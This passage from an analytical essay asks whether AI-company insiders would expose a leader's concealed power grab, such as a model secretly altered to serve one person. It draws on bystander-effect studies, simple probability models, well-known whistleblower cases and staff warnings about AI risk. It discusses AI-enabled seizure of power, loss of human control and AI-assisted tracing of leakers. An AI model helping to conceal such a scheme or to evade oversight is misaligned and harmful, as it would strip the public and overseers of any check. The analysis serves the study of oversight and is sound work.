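In the altruistic case, adding a witness seems to have made disclosure less likely overall. A single insider had about a 60% chance of speaking. If two insiders decide independently and each has a 20% chance of speaking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8² = 36%.

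This is a better argument for the pessimist than the identifiable victim effect. An insider who would expose a coup purely for the public's sake has the kind of motive that weakened in this experiment once someone else could act. But she would also lose her own vote, which gives her a selfish reason to speak. The selfish insiders in the game could have left the other one to pay to blow the whistle, and they showed no sign of doing so. She may be less inclined to wait for a colleague if she thinks of the coup as something that will happen to her, although a vote she might lose in a few years is much less pressing than money at stake in the same session.

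Brink, Eller and Gan (2015), in *Reporting Fraud*, found that people with strong evidence of a fraud were more likely to report it if they alone knew than if others did. When the evidence was weak, it made no difference whether others knew. The bystander effect seemed to come from how personally responsible people felt for reporting. An engineer with only one odd log file may therefore not be affected by the presence of other witnesses yet. It may start to hold her back once she has more evidence, which is when her report would be most useful.

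Employees behave similarly with everyday problems. Maryland Smith Research (2019) describes a survey of 132 employees and their managers at an electronics company, in which people were less willing to speak up about problems they thought were open secrets. The pattern held in experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults, and when the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe and whether they thought speaking up would make a difference. So diffusion of responsibility seems to be a separate obstacle from the belief that reporting is pointless, which was common in the surveys of people who had seen wrongdoing.

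In *The voice bystander effect*, Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) expected people to keep quiet about a problem their colleagues also knew about mostly when those colleagues got on well with managers, and their results supported this. A junior engineer may assume that the head of safety, who sees the chief executive every week, has already raised the matter. Something like this may have happened at Boeing, where colleagues who had Ed Pierson's emails could reasonably have thought he was dealing with the matter.

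Telling a manager about a problem is much less drastic than reporting a crime to a regulator, and many of the participants in this research only said what they would do. *Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) compared hypothetical and real decisions among 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. The same factors affected both, but employees underestimated how much retaliation would influence them. Bystander effects may therefore exist outside the laboratory but matter much less than fear of retaliation. Some evidence, also from hypothetical cases, suggests that other witnesses deter people less when an outside body runs the reporting channel.

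### How many insiders it takes

Suppose again that each of *n* insiders speaks independently with probability *p*, so the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose also that the diffuseness of the harm lowers *p* from 10% to 5%.

| Insiders who know | Chance that anyone speaks, *p* = 10% | Chance that anyone speaks, *p* = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 27% | 14% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
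| 50 | 99% | 92% |

Both values of *p* are invented, since nobody has measured how often insiders would expose a power grab, or how much less often than an ordinary scandal. The pattern is more reliable than the numbers. Among three people, halving *p* nearly halves the chance of disclosure, but among fifty it hardly matters. At these values, it takes slightly more than twice as many insiders to make up for halving *p*, but the leaders may need only a few people if AI does most of the work.

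Insiders don't decide independently, though, because they work for the same leader, hear the same cover story and have similar views about whether a regulator would act. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they all believe the cover story and nobody speaks. Otherwise they all doubt it, and each has a 20% chance of speaking. Each person's overall chance of speaking is still 10%, but the chance that anyone speaks is now ½ × (1 − 0.8ⁿ), which stays below 50% however many people know.

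Each insider may also feel less responsible as the group grows. Suppose a lone insider would have a 10% chance of speaking out, and *n* insiders split the responsibility equally, so that each has a 10%/*n* chance. Adding an insider then barely changes the chance that anyone speaks out, because the others feel less obliged.

| Insiders who know | Independent, 10% each | All believe or all doubt the cover story | Duty divided equally |
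| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 24% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% | 10% |

The chance that someone blows the whistle can be lower than if insiders divided their duty equally. In the altruistic version of Choo and colleagues' game, an equal division between two insiders, at 30% each, would have produced a whistleblower 51% of the time, but the actual figure was 36%.

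The effect of a weaker motive depends on whether insiders share beliefs and how they divide the duty to speak. If fifty insiders all believe or all doubt the cover story, halving each doubter's chance of speaking still leaves the chance of disclosure at about 50%. How abstract the harm is then hardly matters, because disclosure depends on whether they believe the story. If they divide the duty equally, halving a lone insider's 10% chance of speaking halves the chance of disclosure in a group of any size, so a large workforce no longer makes up for a weak motive.

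Insiders can also encourage one another. *Every voice has its bright and dark sides* reports that people who saw a co-worker speak up felt inspired and then spoke up themselves. This can raise the number who follow the first insider, though not the chance that somebody goes first, which is all the formula measures. A company will find several witnesses harder to dismiss than one. But the effect depends on the others learning that somebody has spoken, and the confidential report that protects an insider from public judgment would hide that from them.

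An insider's sense of duty presumably depends on how many others she thinks know, and in a secret scheme she usually can't tell. If her whole department can read the system that holds the strange log file, she may assume that plenty of colleagues have seen it and found an explanation. Suppose only three people have seen it, and each believes ten have. If they divide the duty as before, each has a 1% chance of speaking, and the chance that at least one does is about 3%. An insider who knew that no one else had seen it would have a 10% chance of speaking.

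A company could reduce this problem by making one named person responsible for following up each anomaly. The lone witnesses in Brink and colleagues' study were more willing to report, apparently because they felt personally responsible. But if the named person belongs to the chief executive's circle, the arrangement still gives everyone else a reason to stop worrying about the anomaly.

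## Disclosures made on behalf of the public at large

Some insiders have disclosed wrongdoing that harmed the public without harming anyone they could name. We can't infer from these cases how often this happens, since these insiders, like the whistleblowers at Theranos and Boeing, are famous because they spoke. But even a few cases show that an insider can act without picturing a particular victim, and the reasons these insiders gave suggest what else can motivate disclosure.

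Edward Snowden, Antoine Deltour and Sophie Zhang fit this description. Frances Haugen is a useful contrast, because she could also point to particular groups.

| Who disclosed | What they disclosed | Who bore the harm | How they made it concrete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snowden, 2013 | Mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | Almost anyone with a phone or an email account | Told an interviewer that he could read the interviewer's own emails |
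| Deltour, 2011 or 2012 | Luxembourg's secret tax deals with multinational companies | Countries that lost the tax | He didn't |
| Zhang, 2020 | Governments' use of fake Facebook accounts | Citizens of Honduras, Azerbaijan and other countries | Compared the accounts to crowds that a dictator rounds up |
| Haugen, 2021 | Facebook's research on the harm it caused | Teenagers, and whole societies | Named groups and countries |

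### Edward Snowden

In 2013 Snowden, who worked at an NSA office in Hawaii for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, gave journalists top-secret documents about the agency's surveillance. *Edward Snowden* (Greenwald, MacAskill and Poitras, 2013) draws on several days of interviews with him that June. He told the interviewers that his sole motive was to inform the public, and that the government had "granted itself power it is not entitled to" without public oversight. An insider could say almost the same about a power grab. He also called his disclosure self-interested, because he didn't want to live in a world without privacy. He therefore counted himself among the victims of the surveillance, but he named no others.

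Concern for particular people did influence him, but mostly as a reason to keep quiet. He first thought about exposing government secrets while working for the CIA in Geneva, where he was stationed from 2007. He held back partly because most of the CIA's secrets were "about people, not machines and systems", and disclosing them could have endangered someone. When he did disclose documents, he says, he withheld those that might have harmed people. He became emotional in the interviews only when he talked about his family, whom he feared he could no longer help.

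Research on identifiable victims looks at the people hurt by the wrongdoing, but a whistleblower also has to think about the people the disclosure might hurt, who are often easier to picture. Evidence of a secret loyalty would concern an AI model, so an engineer who revealed it would probably put few people in physical danger. She would not have the worry about endangering people that stopped Snowden from disclosing secrets while he was at the CIA, although she would still have to think about her family and colleagues.

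A defender of premise 1 could cite Snowden's account of a Swiss banker. Snowden claimed that CIA officers trying to recruit the banker got him drunk, encouraged him to drive home, and then offered help after his arrest. Snowden described the incident as formative, and it may have started his disillusionment, but he disclosed nothing at the time, and his disclosures years later were about something else.

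He also waited because he hoped that Barack Obama, elected in 2008, would bring reform. When that didn't happen, he concluded that "you can't wait around for someone else to act". This is diffusion of responsibility from a witness's point of view, and he overcame it when he became convinced that the surveillance would soon be irrevocable. In an interview with Amnesty International UK two years later, he still said the worst of the harm lay in the future, and warned that free societies might cease to exist. Amnesty International Canada's *Edward Snowden* appears to contain the same interview, under the heading "I should have come forward sooner."

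Snowden made the harm concrete for his audience by casting the listener as the victim. Truthdig's *Whistle-Blower Edward Snowden Opens Up About NSA Leak* excerpts a question-and-answer version of the 2013 interviews, in which he told the interviewer that he could see "your emails or your wife's phone". But he said this after he had made his decision, so it is evidence of how he thought he could persuade other people, not necessarily of what had persuaded him.

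### Antoine Deltour

Deltour, an auditor at the accounting firm PwC until 2010, exposed a harm even more diffuse than surveillance. Hundreds of multinational companies had made deals with the Luxembourg authorities to lower their tax bills. According to Transparency International's *LuxLeaks*, corporate tax avoidance makes hundreds of billions of dollars of profits vanish from the countries where companies are based or operate. Each citizen's share of the lost tax is small, and few people would know they had lost anything.

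In December 2014, after Luxembourg charged him with theft and other offences, he explained himself to the newspaper Libération. *‘I acted from conviction’* (2014), from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports that he had expected an auditor to be "on the side of the regulator", but gradually discovered that PwC practised tax avoidance on a massive scale and didn't want to contribute to it. He came closest to describing a harm when he said that lost tax revenue matters more in times of economic turmoil.

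Deltour does not seem to have set out to expose anything. Before leaving PwC he copied some training documents, came across the tax rulings in the firm's database, and copied those too because their content dismayed him. He then approached non-governmental organisations, without success. A French journalist, Édouard Perrin, contacted him while working on a television documentary, which aired in May 2012. Deltour had planned to be an anonymous source. Lara Marlowe of The Irish Times dates the handover of the rulings to 2012, while Transparency International's *What’s it like to be a whistleblower?* says that Deltour told a journalist about the deals in 2011.

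At each step, Deltour could expect the next one to have few consequences for him, so even a modest wish to stop the practice could have been enough. He ended up on trial, but that couldn't influence a decision he had already made. His case therefore shows that someone can disclose a very diffuse harm, but it is weak evidence of whether they would do so if they knew the personal consequences in advance.

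In June 2016, two weeks before the verdict, he told Transparency International that he'd had nobody to talk to except journalists. The tax rulings were routine for both PwC and the Luxembourg government, so neither would have seen anything to report. An insider who suspected her company's leaders of planning a power grab might feel similarly stuck, although a government would have a strong interest in listening to her.

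Deltour said that a petition supporting him, signed by over 200,000 people, helped prove he had served the general interest. A misdiagnosed patient can testify that the wrongdoing hurt her, but nobody could testify that a particular tax ruling had closed their local library. A whistleblower who exposes diffuse harm may need other proof that it matters, and Deltour got that proof from the petition only after his disclosure.

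### Sophie Zhang

Zhang joined Facebook as a data scientist in January 2018, on a team that mostly dealt with spam. In her spare time she looked for fake accounts that promoted politicians. She found that a person who ran the Honduran president's Facebook page was openly operating hundreds of fake accounts and pages. She told a committee of the British Parliament that Facebook took nine months to start an investigation and eleven and a half to take the network down (Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). It was back within two weeks. She also found that Azerbaijan's ruling party was using thousands of fake accounts and pages to harass the opposition.

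Facebook fired Zhang in September 2020. On her last day she posted a memo of several thousand words on the company's internal message board, and BuzzFeed News obtained it and published parts. Van Houwelingen and colleagues open their paper by saying that Zhang leaked the memo, and they present her words about being torn between the company and the world as her answer when asked why. According to BuzzFeed News, those words come from the memo. Zhang declined to talk to its reporters, and she had written that she didn't want the memo to become public because she feared for her safety and didn't want to disrupt the company's preparations for the US election.

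Her loyalty to the world therefore explains why she told her colleagues, but not why the public found out. She turned down a $64,000 severance package so that she could tell them, because accepting it would have required her to sign a non-disparagement agreement. By May 2021 she was giving interviews under her own name.

Zhang's most striking reason was guilt. She wrote that she had "blood on my hands". In *Facebook whistleblower*, Ortutay (2021) asked what she meant, and she replied that whether Facebook acted seemed to depend entirely on how much noise she made, and that she had sometimes waited too long. In the memo she recalled finding fake activity in Bolivia and deciding not to prioritise it. Months later, the country fell into turmoil and dozens died in protests. She thought the effect of each such decision was probably small, but she still felt responsible. Laboratory participants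 expected to feel less guilt about anonymous victims, but Zhang felt so guilty about people she could not identify that she lost sleep.

Zhang's colleagues saw the same evidence and mostly agreed that it was terrible, but they couldn't agree whose job it was to deal with it. She was the only person actively looking for this activity, so she had nobody to leave it to. She could also remove fake accounts herself, so each failure to act felt like her own decision. An engineer who is alone in knowing about a secret loyalty might feel alone in the same way, but she probably couldn't remove it herself.

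Closeness to the victims doesn't explain her choice of cases either. She wrote that people were shocked to see her fighting for small countries, and that she chose Honduras and Azerbaijan because she saw the most ongoing harm there.

Zhang found the harm easier to feel than to explain. Baroness Kidron, a member of the parliamentary committee, asked her how fake activity was harmful. Zhang began with the different types of bots and a British example that she thought had made no difference to an election. Kidron interrupted to ask why it was important. Zhang then said that it "degrades the democratic conversation", and compared fake accounts to the crowd of 100,000 that the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu had bussed in to support him. On the internet, she said, a small number of people can easily pretend to be a very large number.

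The comparison makes the wrong vivid but identifies no one who was hurt. In Zhang's evidence, the person who came closest to being an identified victim was the Azerbaijani opposition leader Ali Karimli. To her surprise, he responded to her disclosure by thanking Facebook for a platform that let the opposition be heard, and then suggested that the company hire someone who spoke Azerbaijani.

### Frances Haugen

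Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in October 2021 after leaking internal research. In *Statement of Frances Haugen* (Haugen, 2021), she says that the company's products "harm children, stoke division, weaken our democracy". Outlets such as Michigan Public (2021) prominently covered evidence in the leaked research that Instagram negatively affected some teenagers.

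Three weeks later, she emphasized a different harm in her evidence to the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill. A member asked whether it was a mistake for the British bill to cover harm to individuals but not to society. She said it was, and that "a core part of why I came forward" was the effect of Facebook's choices on places such as poorer countries. She thought the violence in Ethiopia was only the beginning. She was responding to a question about harm to society, and her answer doesn't mean that she cared less about teenagers. But it suggests that the harm that dominated the news was not her only motive, and perhaps not the main one.

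She also had an identified victim in mind, though not one of Facebook's teenage users. According to CBS News' *Whistleblower*, Haugen had lost a friend to online conspiracy theories and agreed to join Facebook in 2019 only if she could work against misinformation. She said that she never wanted anyone else to feel the same pain. This is the best support for premise 1 among the four, but the loss explains why she took the job better than why she disclosed the research two years later. Her friend's experience seems to have made her care about strangers, which an abstract description of misinformation might not have done.

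Haugen told the committee that she came forward when she did because Facebook's failures were making it harder to regulate Facebook. She pointed out that an oil spill doesn't make it harder to regulate oil companies. Like Snowden, she acted because she thought the chance to correct the problem was disappearing. A power grab would make correction extremely difficult, so an insider who recognised one early enough might hurry to disclose it instead of waiting for better evidence.

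All four had solid evidence of something already happening. Snowden had the agency's own documents, Deltour had the rulings, Haugen had the company's research, and Zhang had traced fake accounts to officials who hardly tried to hide them. None of them had to prove what somebody intended to do in the future. Three of them didn't accuse their leaders of a malicious plan. Deltour regretted that attention had focused on PwC and Luxembourg when the practice was widespread, Zhang attributed most of Facebook's failures to haphazard accidents, and Haugen said that Facebook had never set out to promote divisive content. These cases weaken the claim that people won't disclose diffuse harm, but they leave open whether people will disclose it on weak evidence against their own leaders.

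### What AI company staff have warned about

Insiders at an AI company have already objected to the possibility of one man gaining too much power. In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were negotiating control of a planned for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He warned that the proposed terms could give Musk absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost anything a person can. He argued against creating a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. The email became public in late 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

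Sutskever warned of a dictatorship, a harm with no particular victim, so the obstacle described in premise 4 did not stop him from seeing the danger or objecting to it. But he was not blowing the whistle. He wrote to Musk himself, as a fellow founder who could refuse the terms, and he and Brockman had their own interest in who controlled the company. Musk had also demanded control openly, whereas the colleagues of a chief executive who secretly changed what a model does would not know there was anything to object to.

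In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The dangers they listed ranged from deeper inequality and misinformation to human extinction. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for giving few details. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. The signatories said confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more.

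One of the company's less visible practices did come out around then. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, Kokotajlo had refused to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI after he left, risking about $2 million in shares, or 85% of his family's wealth. A post on the forum LessWrong claimed that the company had bound more than 500 former employees with such agreements. These victims were easy to picture, since they were the signatories' former colleagues and sometimes the signatories themselves. A pessimist could fairly point out that the insiders gave concrete evidence of harm to people they knew but only a general warning of harm to everyone.

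This pattern looks less like a rule in AIWI's larger collection. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22 of them. Six involve named people, and 16 involve anonymous insiders who spoke to journalists. In these cases, the disclosers revealed information their companies had not made public.

| Who spoke | What they revealed | Who was at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for the Chinese government | Internet users in China |
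| Anonymous insiders, OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety tests for leading models cut from months to days | The public |
| Anonymous source, Meta, August 2025 | Rules allowing chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors | Children as a group |
| More than 30 current and former workers, xAI, September 2025 | A chatbot that produced child sexual abuse material | Children as a group |
| Anonymous engineers, Anthropic, January 2026 | Concern about Pentagon pressure to drop limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance | The public, and people in war zones |

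The OpenAI disclosure about safety tests is the most useful comparison for a power grab. Insiders told journalists even though the harm might never happen and nobody could say who would suffer it. They had the advantage of being able to observe that a test had been cut from months to days, whereas employees can't observe a chief executive's intentions.

None of the patterns that AIWI finds across the anonymous cases is about a company's leaders trying to seize power. That may be because nobody has tried, nobody has noticed, or nobody has spoken up, and the collection doesn't show which. It also can't show how often disclosure works. AIWI says that some change at the company followed in all six named cases, but it chose those six from a much longer list and did not ask the companies to confirm the public accounts.

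Anonymity may also protect insiders at an AI company less than it protected earlier whistleblowers. AIWI describes a report from February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to employees' messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare leaked news stories with internal records and find out which employees had seen the information. Someone who copied files as casually as Deltour did would take a greater risk there.

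### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Nolan attributes the letter to growing concern about AI causing human extinction or escaping human control.

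The later open letter had a hundred times as many signers as the 2024 letter. Open letters may avoid the bystander effect because each new signature makes the next one safer. Insiders who discovered a power grab would have no letter to sign, and trying to start one would alert the people they suspected.

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had researched how to train AI models after doing similar work at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his post, in which he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The harm he warned of would fall on everyone, including his readers and himself.

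Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people, though he believed it was trying its best. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned.

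The replies show that little of this was secret. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent had already put a 10% chance on humanity losing control of advanced AI, with extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI would also have to describe major risks to investors before selling shares to the public. Coxon claimed to reveal only that executives and senior researchers admit to more fear in private than in the press. Outsiders can't easily check even that, and Axios reports that critics accuse the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that favours them.

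### Why a warning is not a disclosure

Coxon and the signatories warned of a danger that their own leaders say they also worry about. An insider who exposes a power grab would accuse those leaders of causing the danger and hiding it. People who give the first kind of warning may not expose a power grab, because the two acts require different evidence and have different consequences for the person speaking out.

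| | Warning about a shared danger | Exposing a leader's concealed scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Expert judgement is enough | Documents, logs or testimony |
| Person accused | Usually nobody in particular | The chief executive or his circle |
| What colleagues think | Many agree openly | Most know nothing about it |
| If the speaker is wrong | An inaccurate forecast | Innocent people face a grave accusation |

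Suppose an employee values preventing a catastrophe at 100, whether it comes from runaway AI or from her chief executive. A public warning might have only a 5% chance of helping, but if her employer tolerates it, the expected loss from retaliation might be as low as 2. Her push to speak is 5 − 2 = 3, so she signs the letter. For the secret loyalty, use the earlier figures: a 67% chance that she is right, a 20% chance that disclosure works, an expected loss of 15 from retaliation, and a loss of 20 if her accusation is false. Her push to disclose is 13.4 − 15 − 6.6, or about −8, so she keeps quiet. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same person could sign every open letter and still stay silent about a power grab, even if she cares just as much about preventing it.

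The warnings are some evidence of how much she values preventing harm. More than a thousand people signed warnings about a danger that is diffuse, uncertain and in the future, so those features can't have made them indifferent. A few of them, such as Kokotajlo, risked a great deal. This counts against premise 5, at least for people who choose to work in AI.

But concern for humanity is compatible with loyalty to the company. Coxon said people at Anthropic understood the dangers and carried on because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Marks said companies keep building AI partly because they fear less responsible competitors. Employees who already think this way might readily believe a cover story that presents a power grab as a way to stop such competitors, especially if they are among those who worry most about what AI could do in the wrong hands.

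In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, for reasons that Platformer describes as related to governance. The vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back, and he returned five days later. Many of them had shares that could be worth millions if the company prospered. The board had not accused him of trying to seize power, so employees weren't choosing between him and the public. Still, the episode suggests that an insider who took evidence against a popular leader to the board might find most of her colleagues on the leader's side.

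Resigning in protest can also make a later disclosure less likely, because it removes the people most willing to speak. Suppose fifty insiders would come across a future power grab. Ten of them are deeply worried about the company, and each has a 20% chance of disclosing it. The other forty each have a 2% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ × 0.98⁴⁰, or about 95%. If the ten worried employees have left, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

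These figures leave out what former employees can do, such as lobbying for protections or helping a frightened colleague find a lawyer, but they can no longer see the log files. Coxon urged other researchers to consider whether to keep working quietly or call for different conditions. Zhang, who had much more reason to be bitter about her employer, encouraged her colleagues to stay, fix Facebook from within, and find others there who shared their convictions.
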